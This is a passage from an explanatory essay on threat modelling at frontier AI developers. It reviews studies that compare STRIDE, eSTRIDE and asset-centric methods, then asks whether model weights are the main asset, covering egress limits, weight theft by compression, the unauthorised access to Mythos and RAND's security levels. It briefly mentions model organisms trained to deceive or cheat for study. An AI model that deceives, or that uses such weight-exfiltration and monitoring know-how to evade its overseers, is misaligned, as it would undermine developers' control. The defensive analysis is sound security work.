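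Shostack has a stake in this question because he created Microsoft's diagram-first tool, and he warns in the same chapter that people who design a method are too proud of it to assess it well. He also admits that the tool can be tedious, because similar threats keep recurring and people copy and paste them. Some builders can safely ignore his objection. An engineer responsible for a small program that stores passwords knows what the asset is and can quickly find everything that touches it.

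Executives have less reason to worry about completeness or the effort of tracing. They need to list only the few losses that would hurt the company most, and somebody else will draw the system. Ranking is also their job, so it makes little sense to tell them to leave it until last. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which Shostack signed, says that the outcomes of threat modelling are meaningful when they are of value to stakeholders, and executives are often the stakeholders who pay. But the different meanings of "asset" can still cause them trouble. If the board lists "reputation", an engineer can't do much until someone says which events would damage it.

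The work of following an asset through the organisation may be most of what a client pays a consultant for. The consultant has to follow the business processes to learn how the systems connect and, as Shostack notes, has to retrace that path to report the results. The consultant still ends up with a model of the system, as Shostack predicts, but the client didn't have one before.

People who write standards should worry most about the ambiguity, since a loose definition in a standard reaches every team that uses it. W3C could avoid much of the confusion by removing the phrase about elements inside a threat model, or by adopting two categories like threatware's. Standards writers can also address the objections about completeness and the missing link from assets to threats by publishing a closed list of asset types and a shared catalogue of attacks, which few teams could produce on their own.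 They can't solve the bank's problem in advance, because the number of systems that can reach the ledger differs from bank to bank.

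## What comparative studies have found

Researchers have tested one part of the argument over assets fairly directly: whether a team should set priorities before or after it searches for threats. In ordinary STRIDE, which is risk-last, the team ranks threats after finding them. In eSTRIDE, a risk-first variant, the team decides what matters most before looking for threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared the two methods at two automotive companies. A 2019 version of the paper covers only the first company.

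### Marking the assets first

An eSTRIDE team also begins with a data-flow diagram, so the experiment tested whether adding assets early helps and did not test working without a diagram. The team marks each asset's source and destination, which of its security properties matter, and how much. It also writes down its assumptions, for example that a connection is already encrypted. It then follows the path of each asset with a high-priority property and considers only the threats to that property, instead of going through the diagram element by element.

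The first company makes trucks, and the main asset was a software update that a driver can install on the truck's control computers from a phone. The most important requirement is that nobody has altered the update, so a team can skip information disclosure and denial of service. It still has to consider spoofing and elevation of privilege, because an attacker could use either to tamper with the update.

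If a team at the AI developer gave high priority only to the confidentiality of the weights, it would follow them through seven elements of the diagram. Dropping tampering, repudiation and denial of service would leave 13 of the 61 STRIDE prompts. This would save a lot of work, but the 48 prompts the team skipped would include tampering with the evaluation process.

At the truck maker, a team of three used STRIDE and a team of four used eSTRIDE. Most had security training, and each team had six hours over two days to draw and analyse the system. At the second company, which develops and tests self-driving technology, two teams of three people with little security background had about ten hours to analyse a test platform. The researchers judged which threats were correct and how serious they were, and discussed doubtful cases with people at the companies.

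| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Second company, STRIDE | Second company, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Wrong or too vague to assess | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Time taken | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE teams, who found more of the lower-priority ones. Overall, the two groups found correct threats at about the same rate, roughly three an hour at the truck maker and six at the second company.

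A team that ranks early may miss serious threats to things it didn't think were important. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. At the second company, the eSTRIDE team missed two of the STRIDE team's six but found eleven that the STRIDE team had missed. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they leave out any threat that neither team thought of, which is the kind that a forgotten asset, such as the email-signing keys, would lead to.

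The evidence is less favourable to the main argument for ranking early, which was that a team might run out of time. The eSTRIDE team at the truck maker spent 2 hours and 20 minutes adding assets and priorities to its diagram. By the end of its first day of work it had found one high-priority threat, while the STRIDE team had found most of its four. If the company had cancelled the second day, STRIDE would have found more high-priority threats. Early ranking seems to suit a team that has time to finish the preparation but not to examine everything afterwards.

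However, with only two pairs of teams, eSTRIDE would have won both comparisons one time in four even if the methods were equally good and only the teams differed. Its lead at the truck maker also shrinks after accounting for the eSTRIDE team's extra member and longer working time. That team found 0.39 high-priority threats per person-hour, against 0.35 for the STRIDE team. The STRIDE team had the same six hours available but chose to finish early. It also had 13 threats rejected because the researchers found the descriptions too thin to assess, and some of those may have been real. At the second company, eSTRIDE's lead was much wider, at 0.87 against 0.29 per person-hour.

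Tuma and colleagues, some of whom invented eSTRIDE, acknowledge that this could have biased their judgements, so they took the doubtful cases to the companies.

Many of the high-priority threats were near trust boundaries, where Shostack tells teams with no other preference to start. Tuma and colleagues suggest that eSTRIDE teams might find serious threats sooner if they also worked inwards from the edge of the system. Shostack also says that ranking can wait until the end, which assumes that the team can rank threats well. At the second company, only 32 percent of the priorities the STRIDE team assigned matched the researchers', compared with 73 percent at the truck maker.

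### What a finished STRIDE analysis leaves out

One attraction of STRIDE is that a team knows when it has finished. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, measured how much a team can miss even when it completes the analysis. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science, in 14 teams, analysed a publishing system for newspapers. They had a catalogue of example threats for each STRIDE category.

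The ten teams of the first two years drew diagrams with about 14 elements and each spent about 25 person-hours on the work. On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and overlooked 39. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams drew much larger diagrams of a version of the system that already had some security controls, and found 0.5 correct threats per hour. Between 19 and 24 percent of reported threats were incorrect, and teams overlooked 64 to 69 percent of the threats they should have found.

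The automotive figures count an hour worked by a whole team as one hour, which makes the students look slower by comparison. Per person, the STRIDE team at the truck maker found about one correct threat an hour, and the STRIDE team at the second company found about two.

Results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and overlooked only two, but it had the smallest diagram and also reported 15 wrong ones. Another found eight and overlooked 52. The number of correct threats had no clear relation to the hours a team spent. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they didn't realise how much they had missed.

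Scandariato and colleagues looked for a pattern in the threats that the teams forgot and found none. They had the impression that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed people. Listing every applicable threat for every element would have produced 214 threats on average, or about 15 per element. This is three times Shostack's rule of thumb, and would give about 250 threats for the AI developer's seventeen elements. The rate of 15 per element includes a lot of repetition, because an eavesdropper who can read one unencrypted flow can probably read the others.

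The true share of overlooked threats could be even higher, because the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in the catalogue. But the participants were students with a few lectures' training, and professionals might do better. The study also tested only one method, so it doesn't show that people would have missed fewer threats by starting somewhere else.

The third-year students' work does allow a rough comparison between thinking about assets and thinking about diagrams. Before they used STRIDE, they wrote security requirements with a framework that treats security as protecting assets from harm. They concentrated on information, such as news stories and editions, and on who could create or change it. They assumed the system would know who its users were, even though their instructions had asked them to address that.

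After using STRIDE, the same students covered passwords, secure connections and what would happen if one defence failed. But they sometimes wrote about protecting a data store instead of the information in it. Scandariato and colleagues attributed this to the diagrams. There were only four teams, and all did the two exercises in the same order, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

### Breadth against consistency

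The Software Engineering Institute compared STRIDE with methods that pay more attention to attackers. More than 250 people took part, from beginners to professionals. They learned one method while analysing an aircraft-maintenance app and another while analysing a drone. The results cover 13 teams that used STRIDE, 17 that used Persona non Grata and 23 that used Security Cards.

Security Cards is a brainstorming method from the University of Washington. Its four groups of cards cover the harm an attack could do to people and the attacker's motivations, resources and methods. A team sorts the cards in each group by how relevant and risky they are for its system, and uses the discussion to think of attacks. The method is meant to draw out unusual ideas that a checklist might miss.

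Teams that invented attackers with Persona non Grata agreed with one another most, but found the narrowest range of threats. The Security Cards teams together found almost every type of threat, but their results varied a lot. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* adds that these teams reported many false positives. STRIDE teams reported few false positives, but their results were inconsistent and seemed to depend more on the members' backgrounds than on the method.

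No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. This is consistent with the finding about Security Cards, because "almost every type" is a total for all 23 teams. If each team found a different third of the threats, together they could cover nearly all of them. Security Cards also had ten more teams than STRIDE, which gave it more chances to find a rare type.

If teams produce similar results but all overlook the same threats, a company gains little by asking a second team to repeat the exercise. With STRIDE or Security Cards, a second team would probably add much more.

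The study may understate how well STRIDE works. It dealt with the early stages of development, and Mead notes that STRIDE is meant for slightly later, when a team knows enough about the design to draw it. The teams also used a lightweight version from Ford. The researchers identified false positives by comparing the teams' threats with a list that professionals had drawn up, and Mead concedes that a threat outside the list might be unusual rather than wrong. Such a comparison would most underrate a method meant to produce unusual ideas.

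None of the three methods starts from assets. But when the institute combined them into a hybrid, it put a step for naming the business goal, assets and security goals before the cards and personas. The study hadn't tested that order. Carnegie Mellon University was still piloting the hybrid when it described the method.

### Starting from what an organisation depends on

In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues ran the closest thing to a field trial of an asset-centric approach, reported in *The Battle for New York*. They taught centre-of-gravity analysis, a method from nineteenth-century military strategy, to 25 of the 67 staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. Each person states the objective of their work, lists the assets that support it, and picks the one on which all the others depend, called the centre of gravity. They work out what that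 asset has to do, what it needs to do it, and what could deprive it of those things. They wait until then to consider who might cause the failure and to plan a defence.

The staff had an hour's class, then an hour-long session to apply the method to their own jobs. They took less than 37 minutes on average to produce a plan. Together they proposed 147 defensive measures. They said about a third were new, another third would improve existing defences, and the rest were already in place. Two senior managers thought that 22 of the 25 staff had chosen a plausible centre of gravity and that 16 of the plans were detailed enough to carry out.

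Thirty days later, 21 of the 25 said they had put at least one of their measures into practice, and 20 said they used ideas from the method in their daily work. After 120 days, Stevens and colleagues checked the city's logs:

- Technicians had installed 1,331 new sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring. These picked up 541 attempted intrusions, 59 of them critical.
- A second login step, which the department had introduced for 80 accounts, stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
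- In a 24-hour trial, the city invited outside researchers to look for flaws in one of its web services. They found three that the department hadn't known about.

These are real improvements, and few studies of threat modelling follow up on what happened to the recommendations. It is harder to say how much the method contributed, because the study had no comparison group and a second login step is such common advice that a consultant with a checklist might have recommended it too. Stevens and colleagues reply that the department already followed the usual standards and still hadn't taken these measures. Perhaps the improvements came from giving experienced people two hours to think about what could go wrong, in which case another method might have done as well.

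The trial also shows how much an asset list depends on who writes it. Of the 18 technicians, 16 chose a digital security tool, such as a firewall, as their centre of gravity. Four of the six people in support roles chose something less tangible, such as funding, policies or relationships. A firewall is valuable mainly for what it protects, so most of the technicians had in effect started from a defence. This supports Shostack's point that people told to start from assets will start from different things, but it doesn't refute the method, since each person was analysing a different job.

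Some of the results would have been hard to get from a data-flow diagram. Four people realised that their work depended too heavily on personal relationships, and two of them recommended putting informal arrangements in writing so they would survive a change of staff. An administrative worker recognised the danger of leaving a wiki and a shared drive open to almost anyone. No job or level of education gave people a clear advantage, which fits Peterson's view that starting from assets brings in people who aren't engineers.

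Nobody drew a diagram of the city's systems first. The participants averaged nearly 15 years' experience in IT and security and were analysing their own work. They could do without a diagram partly because they already knew how the systems fitted together, which a newly arrived consultant would have had to learn.

### Notation and automation

*Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) tested ways of drawing attacks, not ways of finding them. The participants were 38 students from subjects such as political science and international relations. They received news reports of attacks on Revolut, 23andMe and Dropbox, and each student drew the three attacks in three notations. An attack-defence tree breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps and adds countermeasures. An attack graph shows how actions move a system from one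 state to another. CORAS diagrams have separate symbols for the source of the risk, the vulnerability, the incident and the asset.

The notation made little difference to how long the work took or how well the drawings explained the attack. Students found attack graphs less useful than the other two notations, possibly because only attack graphs lacked their own drawing tool. So people without much technical background can describe an attack in any of these notations, at least when they have a journalist's account of it. This does not show whether they could have foreseen the attack. The students who agreed to take part also had much better grades than those who didn't.

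Automation could change some of the trade-offs in these studies. If the Leuven students missed threats because there were too many to consider, a language model might do better, since it doesn't get bored working through many data flows. In *LLM-Assisted CPSTRIDE Threat Modeling for Critical Water Infrastructure*, Elleman, Christian and Hale propose an extension of STRIDE that uses such a model, partly because existing methods rely heavily on human experts. Schiele and Gadyatskaya mention an experiment by Katsikeas and colleagues in which computer-generated attack graphs were more effective than those drawn by experts.

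None of the studies described here compared a threat model written by AI with one written by a team. Researchers running such a test would need to count not only overlooked threats but also irrelevant ones and the time people spent discarding them, because a program that copied every entry in the catalogue would have overlooked nothing by the Leuven measure.

### The untested comparison

None of these studies compared a team that started from assets alone with one that started from a diagram alone. The eSTRIDE teams worked from both assets and a diagram, the Software Engineering Institute left out asset-centric methods, and the New York trial tested only one method.

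A direct test would give two groups of teams the same system. One group would spend the first hour listing assets and the other drawing a diagram, after which both should be free to work as they liked. If Shostack is right, the asset teams would soon be drawing diagrams too, and forbidding it would only handicap them. Researchers would then compare what the groups had found by the end of the day to see whether the first hour still made a difference.

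The judges shouldn't know which team reported which threat, and their list of valid threats shouldn't come from a diagram. If it did, a team would get no credit for realising that one of the forty researchers might take the training recipe to a rival.

None of the studies took place at an AI developer either. The truck maker's case is the closest, since it concerned a valuable file that moves through several computers. But the truck maker mostly needed to stop people from altering the file, while an AI developer also has to stop them from copying it. The teams also analysed one product, not a whole company whose likely attackers include spies.

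New York agreed to publish how many threats its staff had overlooked, as long as the researchers kept the details of its defences vague. An AI developer might be reluctant to let outsiders make the same count, but New York had similar reasons for caution.

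## Whether frontier AI developers have unusually clear crown jewels

Shostack's objection works best against long, vague lists. Someone could accept it for a bank and still argue that frontier AI developers are an exception, because they own one thing so valuable that a team can write it down in a minute and get on with the work. The argument has four premises:

1. Most of the company's value is concentrated in its model weights.
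2. The weights are a file, so the company can say where every copy is.
3. People agree that the weights matter.
4. The file is so large that a thief would struggle to send it out unnoticed.

If these claims are true, most of the objection fails. The team doesn't argue about what an asset is, it knows its list is nearly complete, and it has only a few places to search. It can also identify a threat directly from the size of the file, since anyone who steals the weights over a network has to send out an unusual amount of data.

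RAND made most of this case in its 2024 report, which calls the weights "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work". Reproducing a frontier model from scratch would take data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

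RAND also chose the weights because they are easier to protect than the alternatives. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, and many people need to know it to do their jobs, whereas few need to read the full weights file. That is a sensible reason to protect the weights first, but it doesn't show that everything else is worth less.

### Do people agree about the weights?

Crown jewels seem unusually clear inside a company that sells access to a secret model. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he spent almost half his time "thinking about protecting that one file". He was less worried about losing intellectual property than about the technology reaching people who would misuse it.

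Those two worries put the same item at the top of the list, but they can lead a company to rank its models differently. A company worried about revenue would guard its best-selling model most closely, while one worried about misuse might care more about a version without safeguards, even if that version earns nothing.

There is more dissent outside the companies. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, predicts that protecting weights will become less important as models improve. He compares it to earlier attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and copied music, all of which he watched fail. The comparison with music is weaker than it looks, because a song has to reach customers to be worth anything, while customers can use a closed model without receiving its weights. Even so, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, and Meta later chose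 to publish the weights of its successor.

RAND accepts that there is no point in guarding copies of a model once its weights are public. Whether the weights are crown jewels therefore depends on a business decision about releasing them, and each company knows what it has decided. For a developer that keeps its best models closed, the premise that people agree on the crown jewels holds well enough to put the weights first on the list of assets.

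### Can the company locate them?

Naming money as the asset barely narrows the search at a bank, because nearly every system can reach the ledger. At the example AI developer, training, evaluation and inference all handle the weights. Together with the store and the flows, they make up seven of the diagram's seventeen elements, or 41 percent. The equivalent share is 95 percent of the systems in the bank example and about 5 percent of the programs in the salary spreadsheet example.

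RAND considers five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service, and use by another organisation that runs the model on its own premises.

A developer may also have several sets of weights to protect, each a separate asset. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists the kinds of models that a developer may keep for internal use. Some monitor other models or help with research. Some have no safeguards, so that staff can test what the underlying model can do. Researchers train others, known as model organisms, to deceive or cheat in order to study that behaviour. Others give vetted security specialists more help with hacking than the public gets. The essay warns that some of these variants may never be evaluated for how dangerous they are, particularly if only a small team uses them.

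Another difficulty is that developers who rent computers from cloud providers may know where the weights are but not control who can touch the machines. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues there that copies of the weights of Anthropic's Claude are probably in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, because customers can use Claude through many of them. He thinks a senior executive at one of those companies could have a team extract the weights from a machine, though he put the chance of any of the three attempting it within a year at about 6 percent.

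Clinton replied that Anthropic applies the same protections in its cloud environments as elsewhere. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that even its most privileged staff can't read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating such hardware. He and someone from Anthropic roughly agreed on where the weights were, but disagreed about how many outsiders count as having access to them. Habryka thought Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, and the person from Anthropic doubted that thousands of people at its partners were authorised to reach the weights.

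A developer can do more about this than a bank can. Tax software must be able to change customers' accounts, but a researcher who tests a model usually needs its answers, not its weights. RAND recommends gathering all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems and giving staff interfaces that let them use a model but not easily copy it. If the example developer's evaluation process sent its test questions to inference instead of loading its own copy of the weights, evaluation and the flow that supplied it would no longer handle the file, and the number of elements that do would fall from seven to five.

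Developers can reduce human access in the same way. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time.

So the weights are easy to locate if a company has designed its systems to keep them in few places. To find out whether it has, a team needs a diagram of those systems, as Shostack would expect. The work is still more manageable than at the bank, because the team can follow one kind of file and remove the connections that nobody needs.

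### Does their size protect them?

Sending a file of *S* bytes over a connection of *r* bits per second takes 8*S*/*r* seconds. If a company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a 1-terabyte file of weights takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days, to send. At the same limit, a 10-kilobyte description of a training recipe takes 0.008 seconds.

| What the thief sends | Assumed size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
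|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| Code for a training pipeline (50,000 lines) | 2 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 0.016 seconds |
| Written training recipe | 10 kilobytes | 0.008 seconds | 0.00008 seconds |

Nine days gives a security team a fair chance of noticing, but 2.2 hours may not, especially at night. The protection therefore comes from the limit on outgoing traffic as much as from the size of the file. The company can only set the limit so low, because its answers to customers are outgoing traffic too. Ten megabits per second carries roughly 200,000 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a small service. A service a hundred times larger would need the faster speed in the table if all its traffic left through one connection.

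*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) offers a partial solution. Text compresses very well and weights generally compress less, so a company that compresses its answers can set a stricter limit without cutting off its customers. The paper also explains why limiting the total data that leaves a data centre is an attractive defence. If only 10 gigabytes ever leave, no attacker can steal more than that by any method. Ten gigabytes is only 1 percent of the example file, but it is enough for a million copies of the recipe.

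Attackers can use compression too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that a thief who accepts slow decompression can shrink the weights much further than ordinary methods do, which shortens the transfer and lowers the risk of detection. A company should therefore set its limit well below what the file's normal size would suggest.

Anthropic had a first version of such limits in place by May 2025. It called them preliminary and expected that they would eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. Anthropic also found that introducing the limits forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems. This is a small point in Shostack's favour, since a defence that began with the industry's most obvious asset led the company to study its data flows.

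The size of the weights doesn't prevent every kind of theft. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a company also needs to control who can attach drives to its machines or remove them. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking the weights, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to Mondaq, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which needn't look unusual for a busy customer, and a limit on total traffic wouldn't stop this kind of copying.

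### Is most of the value in the weights?

This is the weakest of the four premises. Besides the weights, a developer has code, customers' data and product plans to protect, as Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. It also has algorithmic insights, which are the strongest candidate for crown jewels other than the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide these insights into three groups. Some improve a model before or during its main training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after that training. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it. The definition excludes the weights, raw data and anything already public.

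These insights can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, three years of progress cuts the requirement to about one twenty-third. Researchers published much of that progress, so one company's secrets would be worth less than the full gain, but secrets that put it even a few months ahead could save a rival a large part of its training costs.

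Four properties decide how exposed an insight is:

- **Size and complexity.** A trick that takes two sentences to explain is harder to keep secret than a system of tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** The more people who need an insight for their work, the more people an attacker can approach.
- **Medium and location.** An insight may be in code, documents, slides or somebody's memory, and each of these invites different methods of theft.
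- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes work out an insight from a model's answers or speed, while others leave no visible trace.

How much a thief would want the insight also depends on whether it works on other models and hardware, and on how long it will be before somebody else discovers it or a better technique replaces it.

The example developer's training recipe does badly on most of these. It fits on a few pages, and forty researchers know it. It probably also exists in the code, in internal documents and in messages between colleagues. The company could protect the code perfectly and still lose the recipe to someone who got a researcher to describe it. The recipe's one advantage is that outsiders may not be able to infer it from the finished model.

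Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture on which today's language models build. It was one of the most important ideas in the field, and the experts they consulted thought someone could have given away an idea like it in a phone call or at a party. They base this judgement on examples rather than a measured correlation, but the examples are enough to show that a very valuable insight can be small. A company that guards only its few biggest projects could therefore lose some of its most valuable insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that organisations "might not be able to rely on protecting just a few crown jewels", which is close to the opposite of what RAND's earlier phrase suggests.

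What a thief gains also differs between the two kinds of asset.

| | Stolen weights | A stolen insight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate use | run or modify one finished model | none, for someone who can't apply it |
| What else the thief needs | computers to run the model | often data, engineers and enough computing power to train models |
| How long it helps | until better models overtake the stolen one | possibly through several generations of models |
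| Who benefits most | anyone who wants a powerful model without restrictions | rival developers and states that already build models |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, illustrates the right-hand column. Someone who stole the technique before its inventors published it wouldn't have had a model to run, but could have made all their own later models more useful. A criminal gang could have done little with it except sell it.

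Some insights need much less investment. Techniques for improving an already trained model can be cheap, so a small team might apply them to a model that anyone can download. The gang therefore belongs on the list of attackers for these techniques as well.

The two kinds of asset also differ in when they need protection. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the secrets behind very advanced AI need the highest level of security years before the weights do, because researchers work out the techniques before anyone trains the model. A company that waited until it had dangerous weights to protect might already have lost the techniques for producing them.

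The weights are still a reasonable choice for the top of the list. They are far more valuable than the training recipe to an attacker who can't train a frontier model, and they can reveal some of the insights used to produce them. But a rival with its own computers and engineers might prefer the recipe.

### Two cases from 2026

Two events from 2026 show what a list headed "weights" can leave out even when nobody is after the training recipe.

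The first concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking abilities. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, from The Next Web, reports that a small group on a private Discord channel got into the model on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but it had kept using the model and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

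Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. On that account, nobody stole the weights, but the group still gained the use of a model that Anthropic had decided most people shouldn't have. An asset-centric team would have had to list "who can use Mythos" separately from "the Mythos weights", and might also have listed the information about Anthropic's practices as a stepping stone.

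A system-centric team had a better chance of noticing the problem. STRIDE's spoofing prompt for customers would lead the team to ask whether someone could pass as an approved user. But the team would have noticed the problem only if its diagram included the vendor, and the example developer's diagram doesn't.

Stealing the weights would still have been worse, because Anthropic can cut off an unauthorised user once it finds the account but can do nothing about a private copy. The case shows that a company can protect its weights and still lose control over who uses the model.

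The second case is something that a model helped to discover. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and weren't publishing their methods or the exact discovery dates.

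The findings aren't weights, and they don't fit the definition of algorithmic insights because they don't make AI systems better. A company that had carefully followed both RAND reports could have protected its models and research methods without having a category for the findings. They would count as outputs in the list by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, but so would every recipe a model writes. The category doesn't distinguish ordinary outputs from a rare one that might be worth more to a spy agency than the model's source code.

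Nobody could have listed these weaknesses before finding them. This is the wheelbarrow problem again, except that here the asset, knowledge of the weaknesses, didn't yet exist when the team would have written its list. A company could have added a general entry, such as "dangerous things our models discover", and decided in advance who would handle them. That would have been useful, but it requires someone to start from the system and ask what it produces.

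The findings are also hard to contain. A mathematical weakness may take only a few pages to explain, so limiting outgoing traffic offers no protection. The findings may not stay secret anyway, since other researchers could make similar discoveries. Unusually for an asset, the secret will become less valuable to an attacker as its owner persuades other organisations to switch to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

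The weights also matter in this case, because someone who stole one of the unreleased models might be able to use it to rediscover the weaknesses. The companies may have had this in mind, since they said they had tightened security around their most capable models as well as around the findings.

### Which assets the argument covers

The premises hold to different degrees for the different things an AI developer needs to keep secret.

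| Asset | Would a first list include it? | Can the company count the copies? | Would a limit on outgoing data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | yes | yes, if it keeps them on a few systems | yes, if the limit is low enough |
| Raw training data | yes | often not, since others may hold the same data | yes, because it can be larger than the weights |
| Source code | yes | with difficulty, since developers work on it every day | no |
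| Training recipe | perhaps | no, because people remember it | no |
| Use of a restricted model | perhaps not | it can count accounts, including vendors' accounts | no |
| A dangerous discovery | not before someone makes it | at first, while few people know | no |

Only the weights score well in all three columns, and only at a company that has done the necessary work. Raw training data is also large, but RAND notes that much of it comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so guarding one company's copy achieves less.

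Even for the weights, the argument covers only theft. The file's size doesn't hinder an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, because they don't have to send a terabyte anywhere. They can tamper with the training data, which makes most of the diagram relevant again. RAND's 2024 report excludes that kind of tampering from its scope.

A frontier developer therefore has a good case for listing model weights as its first asset and starting work on preventing their theft before it has finished its system diagram. The decision takes a minute, people inside the company are unlikely to dispute it, and it leads directly to measures such as limits on outgoing traffic. The case for listing further assets in the same way is much weaker, because by the second or third the team has to decide whether the training recipe is one asset or forty, whether access to a model counts, and how to list discoveries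 that nobody has made yet.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that developers keep an inventory of their internal models, and suggests that they might extend it to training data and proprietary algorithms. This risks repeating the process Shostack criticised, but the inventory would have a purpose, which that process lacked. Companies would use it to find models that pose more risk than the best one they have released, and protect those more strongly. To judge that risk, a company would have to consider what access each model has to its internal systems and what an attacker could do with it, neither of which it can learn from an inventory entry.

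## How published security proposals for AI labs combine the three

A company that puts its model weights at the top of an asset list still has to decide whom to defend them against, and how well. Several published proposals for frontier AI developers address those questions. None of them starts from the system, and they differ a good deal in how much of it they describe later.

### RAND's route from one asset to five levels

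RAND chose its asset while setting the scope of its 2024 report, before the analysis began. The report covers the weights of frontier models and only the risk that someone steals or copies them. The analysis then had four steps:

1. Define the attackers, which produced the five operational capacities.
2. List the attack vectors. There are 38 in nine categories, from guessing passwords to getting a spy hired. A vector qualified if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.
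3. Score each vector for each level of attacker. Experts gave estimates, commented on the tentative results and then argued about them in workshops. Some answered with ranges or comments instead of exact scores, so the final numbers are a rough consensus, not averages.
4. Choose the defences for each security level, using the scores as a guide.

The choice of asset keeps the list of vectors manageable. Poisoned training data isn't on it, for example, because poisoning is unlikely to help a thief get the weights. How much defence is enough then depends on the attackers.

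Side-channel attacks show how a vector gets from the list to a security level. In these attacks, the attacker recovers secrets from a machine's physical by-products, such as its power use, timing or radio emissions. RAND scores this vector 1 for amateurs (OC1), lone professionals (OC2) and criminal syndicates (OC3), which means each has at most a 20 percent chance of success. The score is 2 for a standard state operation (OC4), or a 20 to 40 percent chance, and 3 for a top-priority one (OC5), or a 40 to 60 percent chance.

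The first score above 1 is at OC4, so the defences begin at SL4. A company at that level has to protect its weight storage against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that use stray emissions. At SL5 it adds stronger measures, such as artificial noise and random-looking delays, and makes the model take the same time over every answer so that attackers can't learn anything from the timing. Side channels were among the vectors the experts disagreed about most. If they had settled on 2 for OC3, a company worried only about criminals and its own staff would need some of these defences too.

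Applying the same test to all 38 rows of the table gives the following counts.

| Attacker | Vectors that first score above 1 at this level | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 10 |
| OC2 | 5 | 15 |
| OC3 | 14 | 29 |
| OC4 | 8 | 37 |
| OC5 | 1 | 38 |

The largest jump is at OC3, where the scores for bribery and extortion rise from 1 to 4. OC5 adds only military takeover. So a company that followed the scores mechanically would have almost nothing new to do at SL5, although it would face a far stronger attacker.

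RAND set its security levels partly by considering how defences interact and how many layers a company needs in case some fail. The levels are cumulative, and each should stop attackers of the matching operational capacity.

| Level | Examples of what it adds for the weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | encryption as far as practical; a log of who had access | not specified |
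| SL2 | storage only on servers; monitoring of copies across the network | not specified |
| SL3 | software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive access | 2 |
| SL4 | hardware limits on how fast data can leave; hardware that shields the weights while a model runs | 4 |
| SL5 | storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access | 8 |

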